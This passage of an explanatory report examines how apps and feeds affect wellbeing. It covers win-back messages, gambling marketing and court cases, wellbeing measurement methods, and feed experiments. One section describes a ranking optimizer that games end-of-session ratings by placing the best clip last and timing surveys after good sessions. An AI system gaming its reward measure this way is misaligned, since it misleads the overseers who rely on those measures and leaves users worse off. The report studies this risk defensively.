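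In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 for a neutral reply, 74 for the grabbed arm, 70 for the plea and 43 for the hint. The hint was the tactic that kept people longest, and its rating was not significantly different from the neutral reply's, so a company that tracked only how many users left might see no reason to drop it.

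The participants were paid strangers in a single conversation. Keeping someone for another minute and a half is also a much smaller effect than bringing back someone who has quit.

### The weeks after cutting down

The social media experiment in *Digital Addiction*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, followed people for longer. About 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use over about three weeks. They also gave some randomly chosen participants a tool for setting daily limits, without paying them to use it.

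The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, use was still 19 minutes a day lower, about a third of the original reduction. Over the next three weeks it was 12 minutes lower, about a fifth. The limit-setting tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. People who could already keep their phone use to the amount they wanted would have had little need for the tool.

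Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems, but this estimate is less certain than these measured reductions because it depends on their model's assumptions. The participants were also people who answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in spring 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

The results suggest that the first weeks after cutting down matter most, because the old habit is weaker but not gone. The experiment didn't vary notifications, so it can't show whether they helped bring use back up. A platform could find out by muting notifications for a random half of the people who have just cut down.

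### Gambling companies and customers who stop

Online gambling has the best-documented win-back messages, partly because British law lets customers demand the data a company holds on them. The New York Times' *What a gambling app knows about you* describes a man named Gregg who obtained his records from Sky Bet. After he stopped gambling, the company's profiling software labelled him a customer to "win back" and estimated that he would be worth about $1,500 if he started again. Marketing software flagged him as likely to open promotional emails, and he was then sent some, including one promoting a chance to win more than $40,000 on slots.

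The $1,500 estimate shows how strong the incentive is. If an email raised Gregg's chance of returning by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $1.50 to the company, far more than it costs to send.

Other accounts describe gambling companies sending offers to people who are losing or have paused. In the University of Bristol press release *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm*, a recovering gambler named Naman Jawaid recalls that he would get a free bet if he hadn't bet for a few days. The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked* (2025) reports that the betting company PointsBet kept sending offers to a psychiatrist who had told her sister that she had a gambling problem. One offered $30 in casino credits for every $1,000 she wagered on slots, up to $1,000 in credits over 72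 hours. She would have had to wager more than $33,000 to earn the full amount. VIP sports bettors made up 0.5% of PointsBet's customers in 2019 and 2020 but produced more than 70% of its revenue, so losing even one was expensive.

Even people who had asked to be kept away from gambling have received promotions. According to Decision Marketing's *Marketing under fire as bookies are hit by £12m fines*, Britain's Gambling Commission fined Sky Betting and Gaming £1.17 million for an email campaign on 2 November 2021. The email promoted Sky Vegas to 249,159 customers who had opted out of marketing and 41,395 who had excluded themselves from online gambling. The fine shows that the company sent the emails, but not how many of those people gambled as a result.

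### The case of RTM v Bonne Terre

In the main English court case on this kind of profiling, a customer anonymized as RTM sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming over their use of his data between 2017 and early 2019, when he was a problem gambler. He argued that their targeted marketing had made him gamble and lose more. Because he kept gambling, the case shows how a company treated a losing customer rather than one who had stopped.

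The evidence included the company's prediction models. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* reports that one model flagged customers with "abnormally high activity" in a game so that staff could improve their offers. Computer Weekly's *High Court* quotes the judge's finding that the models identified RTM as a "high-value" customer but never as risky enough for the company to stop marketing to him. The company had set the financial triggers for stopping so high that a man of his modest means could not have reached them, even when he was gambling all the money he could get. An examiner should therefore check whether a safeguard is triggered by a fixed sum or by spending more than the person can afford.

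In January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM. The judge accepted that RTM had taken deliberate steps indicating consent, but found that his gambling problem had impaired his choices too much for the consent to be valid. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on all five grounds the company had raised (*RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, 2026).

The appeal judges held that the test of consent is objective. A company must prove that the customer did something to signal agreement, such as ticking a box, and that this signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what the customer was thinking, and it is irrelevant to consent whether his addiction impaired his choices. The judges also found no evidence that the company had used data from cookies to target the emails, calls and offers RTM complained about. It had built its profiles mainly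 from his transactions. News reports from 2025 that describe the cookies as the source of this marketing are therefore out of date.

The Court of Appeal said the case had to return to the High Court, which had not yet decided RTM's claim that the company used his data unfairly. Lord Justice Warby suggested that using someone's data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that their ability to choose was compromised. The company's lawyer had accepted that a gambling firm could not rely on its "legitimate interests", another legal basis for using data, to market to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler. Internal risk scores could therefore matter in future cases even though they don't affect consent.

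The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, reprimanded the company in 2024 for using advertising cookies without consent in early 2023, but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers, according to Computer Weekly. Targeting could harm these gamblers even if it wasn't deliberate.

### Whether the messages increase gambling

Heavy gamblers may get more offers because they gamble more, so a correlation between offers and gambling doesn't show that offers increase gambling. In *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment with Australians who regularly bet on sports or races. The researchers asked one group to opt out of emails, texts, calls and app notifications from every betting company they used. The control group continued as usual. Both groups reported their betting every two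 days for two weeks.

The people who opted out placed 23% fewer bets and spent 39% less. They also reported 67% fewer short-term harms, such as distress about their betting.

These figures may be too large. The researchers assigned about 247 people to opt out but excluded 151 for not sending proof, which left 96. The 131 people in the control group didn't have to send proof. Someone who takes screenshots for every betting account may be more determined to cut down than someone who doesn't, and the two groups' similar ages and problem-gambling scores can't rule this out. Comparing everyone by the group they were assigned to would have avoided this problem. The participants also knew which group they were in, and Rockloff and colleagues call their analysis exploratory because they had not registered it in advance.

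The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. A separate randomized study, *Impact of Wagering Inducements on the Gambling Behaviors, Cognitions, and Emotions*, concluded that betting offers may increase how much people bet and their sense of having lost control. It recommends not sending offers to people who have excluded themselves, even after the exclusion ends. That advice applies to the first session after someone returns.

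Neither experiment tested people who had quit. The evidence on them comes from interviews in *Direct Marketing Experiences Among Individuals With Current and Lifetime Gambling Disorder*. One participant blamed a relapse partly on direct marketing. Most of those who had abstained for a long time said marketing now had little influence on them, and one had turned down a cruise. But anyone whom marketing had led into a lasting relapse would not be in that group, so these interviews can't show that marketing is harmless in the first weeks after quitting.

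### Telling a helpful reminder from a relapse cue

The same message can help one person and harm another. A streak warning helps a learner who forgot to practise, but it is a cue to relapse for one who has decided to stop. The difference is whether the person, when asked later, approves of having returned.

The question has to come later because people often welcome such messages when they arrive. Research published by the Gambling Commission found that gamblers valued promotional offers and saw them as "on the gamblers' side". The trial judge said RTM "wanted the direct marketing material – even perhaps craved it", yet RTM later went to court over it. Ticking a box or opening an email is therefore not enough to show that someone endorses the messages.

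Answers people give after returning can also be unreliable, because someone who has resumed a habit may justify it to herself. The examiner should therefore also ask people about their plans when they leave. If a user said "I want to stop" in March and "I'm glad I came back" in May, she may have changed her mind or may be making excuses. The examiner should report such cases separately.

### A randomized check on lapsed users

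To measure what win-back messages do, a company can randomly withhold them from some of the lapsed users who would normally get them. People who have excluded themselves or asked for no contact should get no messages in either group. A month later, researchers ask everyone in both groups how they feel about their recent use, and ask those who returned whether they regret it.

Suppose each group has 10,000 people and everyone answers.

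| Group | Returned | Returned and regretted it |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 800 (8%) | 160 (1.6%) |
| Message | 1,100 (11%) | 310 (3.1%) |

Of the people who returned in the message group, 28% regretted it. This understates the problem, because many of them would have come back anyway. The message caused 300 extra returns and 150 extra regretted ones, so people regretted half of the returns it caused:

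share of caused returns that people regret = (3.1% − 1.6%) ÷ (11% − 8%) = 50%

The formula assumes that the message never discourages anyone from returning and doesn't change how people feel about returns they would have made anyway. If either assumption looks doubtful, the examiner can still compare satisfaction between the two whole groups. This comparison also includes harm to people who stayed away but had to fight the urge to return.

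The average can hide opposite effects, so the examiner should split the results by the reasons people gave for leaving. People who had been travelling might mostly be glad the message brought them back, while people who were trying to stop might mostly regret returning. In that case, the company could keep sending the message to the travellers.

The survey could itself become a relapse cue, so an independent researcher should send it, without the company's logo or a link to the app, and in the same form to both groups. Low response rates are also a problem. The standard error of the 1.5-point difference in regretted returns is about 0.2 points with 10,000 answers in each group but about 0.7 with 1,000, and the people who answer may not be typical. Return rates come from the company's logs and avoid this problem, but reporting them alone would make the message in the example look like a success,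 because it raised returns by more than a third.

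## Measuring wellbeing over time

A question about regret, like the one in the win-back experiment, records one judgement at one moment. To learn how a system affects someone's wellbeing over time, an examiner has to decide what to ask about, when to ask, whom to ask and how to add up the answers. Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same feed.

### What to ask about

Momentary affect is a good measure of effects that appear within hours, and life satisfaction is better for those that build up over months. Regret after a session reflects the difference between what a person did and what she wanted to do. Measuring regret can identify an enjoyable hour that left her with an hour less sleep, but not any harm she doesn't connect with the session.

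Customer satisfaction is a poor substitute for any of these. Social media scored 75 out of 100 on the American Customer Satisfaction Index in 2026, according to 404 Media, which disputes that this shows people are content. In a survey by Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, which Willison (2025) quotes, 47% of 1,006 people aged 18 to 27 wished that nobody had invented TikTok, and 50% said the same of X. The two surveys covered different groups, but the same person could find TikTok good at what it does and still prefer a world without it. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, concludes that many people use social media because other people do. He also reports that people would pay far less to use a platform than they would demand to give it up, so even a platform's monetary value depends on which question researchers ask.

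*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It reports that changes to ranking typically moved wellbeing and similar broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Answers to narrower questions, such as whether strangers had sent a teenager unwanted messages, changed more readily. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, so a null result from a few hundred people is weak evidence that a change had no effect.

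### When and how to ask

Experience sampling usually uses phone prompts sent at unpredictable times. In *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments*, Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020) sent people aged 50 or older six prompts a day for a week. Prompts came roughly one to three hours apart, and people had eight minutes to start answering. This method relies least on memory, but it is expensive and tiring.

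The same people also filled in a diary each evening, rating the day as a whole. Once during the week they used the day reconstruction method, dividing the previous day into episodes and then rating their feelings in each one. Kahneman and colleagues developed this method as a less demanding alternative to experience sampling. According to *As cold as a fish?*, people write a private account of the whole day before giving any ratings so that they don't rate only the events that stand out.

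Schneider and colleagues had usable data from 90 people. A correlation of 1 in this table would mean two methods ranked those people identically.

| What the researchers calculated | Prompts and evening diary | Day reconstruction and the other two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood | at least 0.95 | at least 0.74 |
| Variability | at least 0.68 | at least 0.38 |
| Inertia (how far a mood carries over) | as low as 0.17 | between 0.03 and 0.41 |

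An evening diary can therefore replace six prompts a day if the examiner only wants to know who is happier on average, but not if they want to study how long a bad mood lasts. These correlations also compare people with each other, so they don't show that an examiner could tell from a diary which of one person's two evenings was better.

Other tests of day reconstruction are fairly encouraging. *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect* describes a comparison with momentary ratings in 94 working women. The two methods correlated at 0.58 to 0.90 after correction for measurement error. *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* tested a short version on 47,222 adults in seven countries and found it adequately reliable. In most of those countries, mood tended to improve through the day, whereas the English respondents in the survey by Bu and colleagues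 felt best early in the day. The countries and methods both differed, so either could have caused the disagreement. An examiner should avoid comparing a morning measured one way with an evening measured another.

In-app surveys are cheap and can reach people within seconds of a post or session, but the answers can depend heavily on wording. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms often got different answers depending on whether they asked if a post angered the user or if it would anger others. On five-point scales, nearly everyone answered 4 or 5. YouTube responded with a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

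Companies can also infer users' answers from their behaviour. One platform at the workshop said that its predictions of what users would say about a post typically correlated at about 0.2 with what they did say. At that level, a post that the model places two standard deviations above average would, on average, be only 0.4 above it. Companies can infer mood from text too, but people don't always express what they feel. *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions* uses a sensible design to check for this. Adolescents rated how sad, nervous and angry they felt and also wrote a few sentences about their recent experiences, so the researchers could compare the words with ratings from the same moment. A company shouldn't treat a mood score from text as a measurement unless it has done a similar check on its own users.

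### Adding up moments

In the 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed measuring how good a period was by integrating momentary feeling over time. The result is a welfare integral, meaning wellbeing added up so that both its level and its duration count:

welfare = m₁ × h₁ + m₂ × h₂ + m₃ × h₃ + …

where m is the mood rating in each stretch of time and h is that stretch's length in hours. With randomly timed prompts, the examiner can simply multiply the average rating by the number of hours.

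Suppose a woman's mood is 5.5 out of 10 before she opens an app. A one-hour session lifts it to 6.5, and for the next two hours it is 4.5.

| Hour | Mood | Difference from 5.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in the app) | 6.5 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −1 | −1 |

An in-app survey at the end of the session records a one-point gain in wellbeing, but integrating the change in wellbeing over all three hours gives a net loss of one point-hour. Both figures are correct. They differ because the survey is taken before wellbeing drops.

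The integral depends on what her mood would have been without the session. If it would have sunk to 5 for the whole evening anyway, the first hour counts as +1.5 and the next two as −0.5 each, for a net gain of half a point-hour. Estimating her mood without the session requires an experiment or something close to one, no matter how the ratings are collected.

Using the integral of wellbeing ratings also requires strong assumptions. A rise from 3 to 4 has to count as much as a rise from 7 to 8, and the order of events can matter only through its effect on the ratings. The integral also leaves out meaning. Someone who spends an evening messaging a grieving friend may feel worse but be glad she did it, so the examiner should collect her later judgement as well.

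### Why memory can disagree

Kahneman and his colleagues found that people's remembered rating of an experience is close to the average of its most intense moment and its last one, rather than to the integral. This is called the peak-end rule. Duration hardly affects the rating, which they called duration neglect. In their best-known experiment, from 1993, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. The longer trial involved more total pain, yet 69% of the participants chose to repeat it.

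The same rule can reverse the ranking of two weeks. The daily ratings here are made up:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Total (point-days) | Peak-end rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 42 | 6 |
| Week B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 36 | 8 |

Week A is better by six point-days, but by the peak-end rule the user remembers week B as two points better. A company that sends one survey on Sunday night would conclude that what it did in week B worked.

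The near-perfect match between diaries and prompts in the study by Schneider and colleagues suggests that memory distorts ordinary days less than this. Most days have no peak as sharp as that Saturday. But a feed can create peaks and determine endings, so the distortion could matter there. People also decide whether to return partly from what they remember, so remembered ratings might predict retention well even where they misstate how the week felt.

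### Measures that describe a course

Two people with the same average can have very different weeks. The standard measures of the difference come from a person's ratings in order:

- **Variability** is the standard deviation of her ratings around her own average.
- **Instability** is the typical size of the jump from one rating to the next. The examiner squares the jumps, averages them and takes the square root.
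- **Inertia** is how strongly one rating predicts the next, usually as the slope of a regression.
- **Recovery time** is how long her mood takes to return to near its usual level after a drop.

Suppose one person's eight ratings over two days are 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6, and another's are 4, 6, 4, 6, 4, 6, 4, 6. Both sets average 5, with a variability of 1. The first person's instability is 0.76 and her inertia is 0.75, since she had a bad day followed by a good one. The second person's instability is 2 and her inertia is −1, since her mood reversed at every prompt. If the low ratings follow sessions in an app, the second pattern suggests short dips after use, while the first could be a single bad day unrelated to the app.

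Inertia gives a rough estimate of recovery. If φ is the inertia, a drop shrinks to φ times its size by the next prompt, then to φ², and so on, so

total cost of a drop = size of drop × hours between prompts ÷ (1 − φ)

With prompts every two hours and φ at 0.5, a one-point drop in wellbeing halves in two hours, and the total loss is 4 point-hours. With φ at 0.8, the drop takes about six hours to halve, and the total loss is 10 point-hours. A feed that causes the same initial drop in two users can therefore do two and a half times as much harm to one as to the other.

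The estimate assumes that every drop fades at the same rate, so it is better to measure recovery directly by following people after particular sessions. Prompts two hours apart can't time a recovery that takes 20 minutes, and people can't reliably reconstruct one for a typical day from memory. *Intra-shift affective dynamics in emergency unit workers* used hour-by-hour recall of a typical working day and states that it did not aim to model real-time changes in mood. Low variability isn't a good sign on its own, because the mood of someone who feels miserable all week also varies very little.

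### Who doesn't answer

An in-app survey reaches only people who still use the app. Suppose 900 users rate their mood 6 and 100 rate it 3, for an average of 5.7. If the unhappy 100 leave, the average rises to 6 even though nobody feels better. Some platforms ask users about a session the next time they open the app, so the answers never cover the session that made someone quit. In notes on its research about teenage girls, Facebook acknowledged that its survey covered only current Instagram users with up-to-date email addresses and couldn't compare them with teenagers who didn't use Instagram.

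Outside panels avoid this problem. Pew Research Center (2026) surveys a representative sample of American 13- to 17-year-olds who live with their parents. But outside studies lose participants too. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a six-month experiment with altered feeds, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) received 16,823 survey responses at signup, 5,700 in the second round and 3,739 in the third. They found no significant differences between the people who dropped out and those who stayed.

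Missing answers distort wellbeing measurements most when people skip prompts because they feel bad. Suppose someone's mood is 3 for 30% of the time and 7 for the rest, so her true average is 5.8. If she answers 80% of prompts when her mood is 7 but only 50% when it is 3, her recorded average is about 6.2.

The evidence on whether people skip prompts when they feel bad is mixed. *Investigating Receptivity and Affect Using Machine Learning* cites a study of 261 people by Murray and colleagues, in which negative feelings and stress made people less likely to answer the next prompt. In *A Novel Experience Sampling Method Tool Integrating Momentary Assessments of Cognitive Biases*, depression and anxiety did not predict missing answers. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* followed psychotherapy outpatients who answered 85% of prompts, and their earlier suicidal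 thoughts did not predict which ones they missed.

All three tests rely on a questionnaire or an earlier answer, because nobody recorded the person's mood at a missed prompt. In *Never miss a beep*, Reiter and Schoedel (2023) partly got around this with phone sensors, which kept recording when people didn't answer. Across 592 people and more than 25,000 prompts, they could predict who would respond. A person's past response rate was the best predictor, followed by physical context such as being at home or at work. Many reasons for missing a prompt are mundane. *In the moment, out of reach?* found that adolescents mostly missed the early prompt because they were asleep and the late-morning one because of school. A schedule with no prompts in the small hours will also miss the woman scrolling at 1:30 a.m.

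An examiner with access to app logs can check whether missed prompts cluster around long or late sessions, and can ask people the next morning to reconstruct the periods they missed. Adding prompts doesn't always help, because asking can itself affect mood. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, a study of suicidal thoughts, 13 of 58 people said that answering had worsened their mood, and 13 said that it had improved their mood.

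### Averages that hide opposite effects

If a feed raises half its users' mood by a point and lowers the other half's by a point, the average effect is zero. A Dutch group including Patti Valkenburg and Ine Beyens has therefore estimated effects for each person separately. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) used 2,155 ratings collected over a week. After passive use, such as scrolling, 46% of the adolescents felt better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse.

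A larger study by the group, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), had much more negative results. It analysed 44,211 evening diaries that 479 adolescents kept over 100 days. On days when they used social media more than usual, the adolescents reported slightly less happiness, with an average standardized effect of −0.08. The researchers classed the effect as negative for 64.3% of the adolescents, absent for 24.4% and positive for 11.3%. TikTok and YouTube had average effects on happiness of −0.09 and −0.08, Snapchat had a slightly positive effect, and WhatsApp had none.

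These percentages need careful interpretation. The researchers counted any correlation below −0.05 as negative, so with an average of −0.08, most adolescents would fall into that group even if social media affected them all identically. With only about 92 diaries per person, chance alone can easily shift an individual correlation by 0.1. The adolescents also reported their use and their happiness on the same evening, so a bad day may have led to more scrolling rather than the reverse.

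The labels also don't last. *Changing or stable?* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024) reports two three-week studies of the same 297 adolescents, six months apart. The correlation between a person's effect in the first study and in the second was only 0.05 to 0.25. A COVID-19 lockdown fell between the studies, the share of prompts answered dropped from 77% to 58%, and noisy estimates would lower the correlation even if the effects were stable. Still, a company couldn't use one such study to permanently label users "vulnerable" or "safe". It would do better to report the spread of effects, with its uncertainty, and to measure again.

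### Surveys inside and outside companies

Platforms usually publish prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking their rules. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) notes that these figures typically don't match the scale of bad experiences that people report. One reason is that even a low prevalence can expose many users to such content. If one view in 2,000 is of a post that breaks the rules, a user who sees 2,000 posts a week has a 63% chance of seeing at least one such post that week. Another reason is that a post can distress someone without breaking any rule.

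Meta has therefore also surveyed users directly. Its TRIPS survey tracked how many people had encountered problems such as bullying or nudity in the past seven days. A second survey, BEEF (the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework), covered a wider range of problems. Documents from former employee Arturo Béjar, released by Senator Blumenthal's office (2023), describe BEEF as part of a "very thorough and methodical" programme.

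In slides that became a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) reported the BEEF results from summer 2021. The survey listed 22 problems and asked each person about five of them, chosen at random. Overall, 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five problems in the previous seven days. The figure was 54.1% among 13- to 15-year-olds, 57.3% among 16- and 17-year-olds, and 31.2% among people aged 45 or over. In the youngest group, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts.

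The 51.6% figure understates how many people had at least one of the 22 problems, because each respondent answered about only five. It also overstates harm, since the list included app crashes and too many ads. Only 67.5% of respondents finished the survey. Still, its design had two strengths. Instagram also surveyed a holdout group that had not received the wellbeing team's recent changes, and found that users with the changes reported disturbing violence less often but worry about data privacy more often. The survey also asked some people how long the feeling from a bad experience lasted, which comes close to measuring recovery time.

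Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reports "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). His criticism is fair about memory and wording, but a holdout comparison cancels much of the error if both groups misremember in the same way.

The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023), which is run outside the companies, began with a representative panel of 1,965 American adults. Users of each service report whether, in the past four weeks, they had a bad personal experience there, saw something bad for the world, learned something useful or felt a meaningful connection. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* gives the results up to January 2025. X had the highest share of users who had seen something bad for the world, at 33%, followed by Facebook at 25%.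 No service changed significantly on that question in two years. Only Nextdoor improved significantly on bad personal experiences. YouTube had the highest share of users who had learned something useful, at 50.9%.

Those rates cover current users only, and X lost more than a quarter of its American adult users over the period. If the people with the worst experiences left, the rate could have stayed steady while the service got worse. The index follows the same panel over time, so its researchers could check for this by looking at what people reported before they left. They could not calculate a welfare integral, though, because a yes-or-no answer about the past month doesn't show how bad an experience was or how long it hurt.

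### When a measure becomes a target

Any of these measures can lose its value once a company rewards people or models for improving it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can lower the share of users who report seeing nudity just by changing the weight on a nudity classifier. This improves what people see but may not change their mood. The researchers also note that platforms can try different wordings of a question until the answers support a decision they already favour.

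An optimizer can do something similar without anyone choosing to. If it is rewarded for high ratings at the end of a session, it can learn to save the best clip for last, which by the peak-end rule would make users remember a poor hour more favorably. If it also controls when the survey appears, it can learn to show the survey after good sessions. An examiner should therefore have someone outside the product team choose at random whom to ask and when. The examiner should also keep at least one measure, such as experience sampling that continues into the next day, out of both the training data and the team's goals.

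## Estimating what feeds do to mood

Researchers have tested the effect claim more directly than the other two. Some have changed the emotional tone of a feed, others have paid people to leave a platform, and a few have changed the order of posts. Most of the effects are small. An effect of 0.06 standard deviations, typical of the larger experiments, would move someone from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to the 52nd.

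### Filtering emotion out of a feed

The best-known experiment ran on Facebook for one week in January 2012 and covered 689,003 people. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether people catch emotions from their friends' posts. Facebook's News Feed hid some posts containing a positive word from one group and some containing a negative word from another. Each time a person loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the person's user ID. For two control groups, the feed hid a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

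| Posts hidden | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 points (0.02 SD) | +0.04 points (0.001 SD as printed) |
| Negative | +0.06 points (0.008 SD) | −0.07 points (0.02 SD) |

Each point is one percent of all the words a person wrote. People who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so hiding positive posts reduced their writing by roughly one positive word for every five people.

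The figure of 0.001, which the paper repeats in its discussion, is probably a misprint. The effect size is roughly 2t ÷ √(number of people), where t is the test statistic. This formula reproduces the other three figures but gives 0.01 for this one.

People also wrote 3.3% fewer words when the feed hid positive posts, and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones. A ranker rewarded for getting people to post would therefore be rewarded for keeping emotional posts in the feed, whatever their effect on mood.

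Critics object that counting words is a crude way to measure emotion, since a post that says "not happy" contains a positive word. Such errors occur in the control groups too, so they are more likely to blur an effect than to create one. A more serious problem is that nobody asked the users how they felt. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back a joke out of tact. Kramer and colleagues reply that simple mimicry can't explain why hiding negative posts led people to use more positive words. But tact could explain it, so the experiment shows that a feed changes what people express, but not how much it changes what they feel.

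The researchers also argue that tiny effects matter at Facebook's scale, where they could alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That total is a reason for a company or a regulator to care, but it doesn't make the change noticeable to any one user.

The study caused an outcry for other reasons. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no third party had reviewed the ethics. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its review board had no role because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, accepted that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on research, but he was still concerned that people may not have given informed consent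 or had a chance to opt out.

Kramer responded publicly that the team cared about Facebook's emotional impact, according to The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014). The team wanted to check the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out. It was also concerned that friends' negativity might make people avoid Facebook, which is a matter of retention as well as welfare.

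The dispute over consent doesn't change the estimate, but getting consent makes it harder to rule out the effect of expectations. Facebook's users didn't know about the experiment, so their expectations can't have influenced the result. Expectations could influence studies in which volunteers agree to give up a platform, because the volunteers know what they have given up.

### Contagion without manipulating anyone

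Researchers can use rain to study emotional contagion without altering a feed. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) analysed Facebook posts from the 100 largest US cities over 1,180 days. A rainy day reduced the number of positive posts by 1.19% and increased the number of negative ones by 1.16%. The researchers then looked at friends in dry cities. If New Yorkers' friends in dry Phoenix post more negatively on days when it rains in New York, the weather in Phoenix can't be the reason.

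"Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks" used rainfall, which changes the mood of people's posts, to estimate how those posts affect friends in other cities. It estimated that each extra positive post led friends to write 1.75 more positive posts, and each extra negative post led them to write 1.29 more negative ones. Two checks support the result. Future rain did not affect today's posts, and controlling for posts about the weather barely changed the estimates.

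The numbers look much larger than those from the 2012 experiment, but they are totals across all of a person's friends. For someone with 200 friends, 1.75 posts is less than one for every hundred friends. Each of those posts can't set off another 1.75, because cheerful posts would then multiply without limit. The method also can't separate the effect of the feed from that of other contact between friends, such as phone calls. This study, which Kramer also co-authored, used the same word-counting software, so the same doubt remains about whether words reflect feelings.

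*Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) is a purely observational study of 3,800 Twitter users. For each tweet that met their criteria, Ferrara and Yang collected everything posted in the previous hour by the accounts the user followed. Before a negative tweet, 21.6% of those posts were negative, compared with 17.3% in a reshuffled baseline. Before a positive tweet, 38.9% were positive, compared with 34.4% in the baseline.

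This is weak evidence of contagion. The baseline pooled posts from every user's feed, so a pessimist who follows other pessimists would produce the same gap without being influenced by them. Reshuffling each user's own feed would have been a better test. Bad news that reaches everyone at once would also make posts and replies match. Ferrara and Yang acknowledge that similarity between connected users may affect the size of their result, and that their software can't detect sarcasm. They also divide users into more and less "susceptible" groups, but a user could look susceptible just by sharing interests with the people they follow.

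### Paying people to leave

In deactivation experiments, researchers ask people how they feel. In 2018 Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users and paid a random group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the US midterm elections. According to Space Daily's *When economists paid about 2,800 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts* (2026), those who left reported greater life satisfaction and more time with family, though most went back afterwards. Deactivation improved wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations.

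A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the others $25 to stay off for only the first week. The comparison therefore covers the remaining five weeks. At the end, people reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

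The combined score improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for people who left Instagram. The Facebook estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.09. The Instagram result is significant on its own (p = 0.016) but not after correction for the study's many other outcomes. Allcott and colleagues published the study in a journal in November 2026 with the same two averages.

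On the original answer scale, the average change is equivalent to 3.8% of people moving up one step, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15% (the paper prints these two figures in the wrong order).

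People who left Facebook or Instagram replaced much of that time with other apps, so the experiment mostly compared one app with others. In a subset whose phones were tracked, leaving Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram cut its use by 20 minutes a day and did not significantly reduce total app use. If TikTok and YouTube affect mood in the same way as Instagram, leaving Instagram for them would show little benefit even if all three did harm.

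People who stayed on the platforms felt 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations worse around the election than before or after it, so some of the benefit of leaving could have come from avoiding politics. But the effect was not significantly larger for people who were more politically active, and only about 6% of what people saw on Facebook in 2020 was political. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, which is a bigger obstacle to applying the results to all users.

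Meta employees were among the co-authors, but the academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

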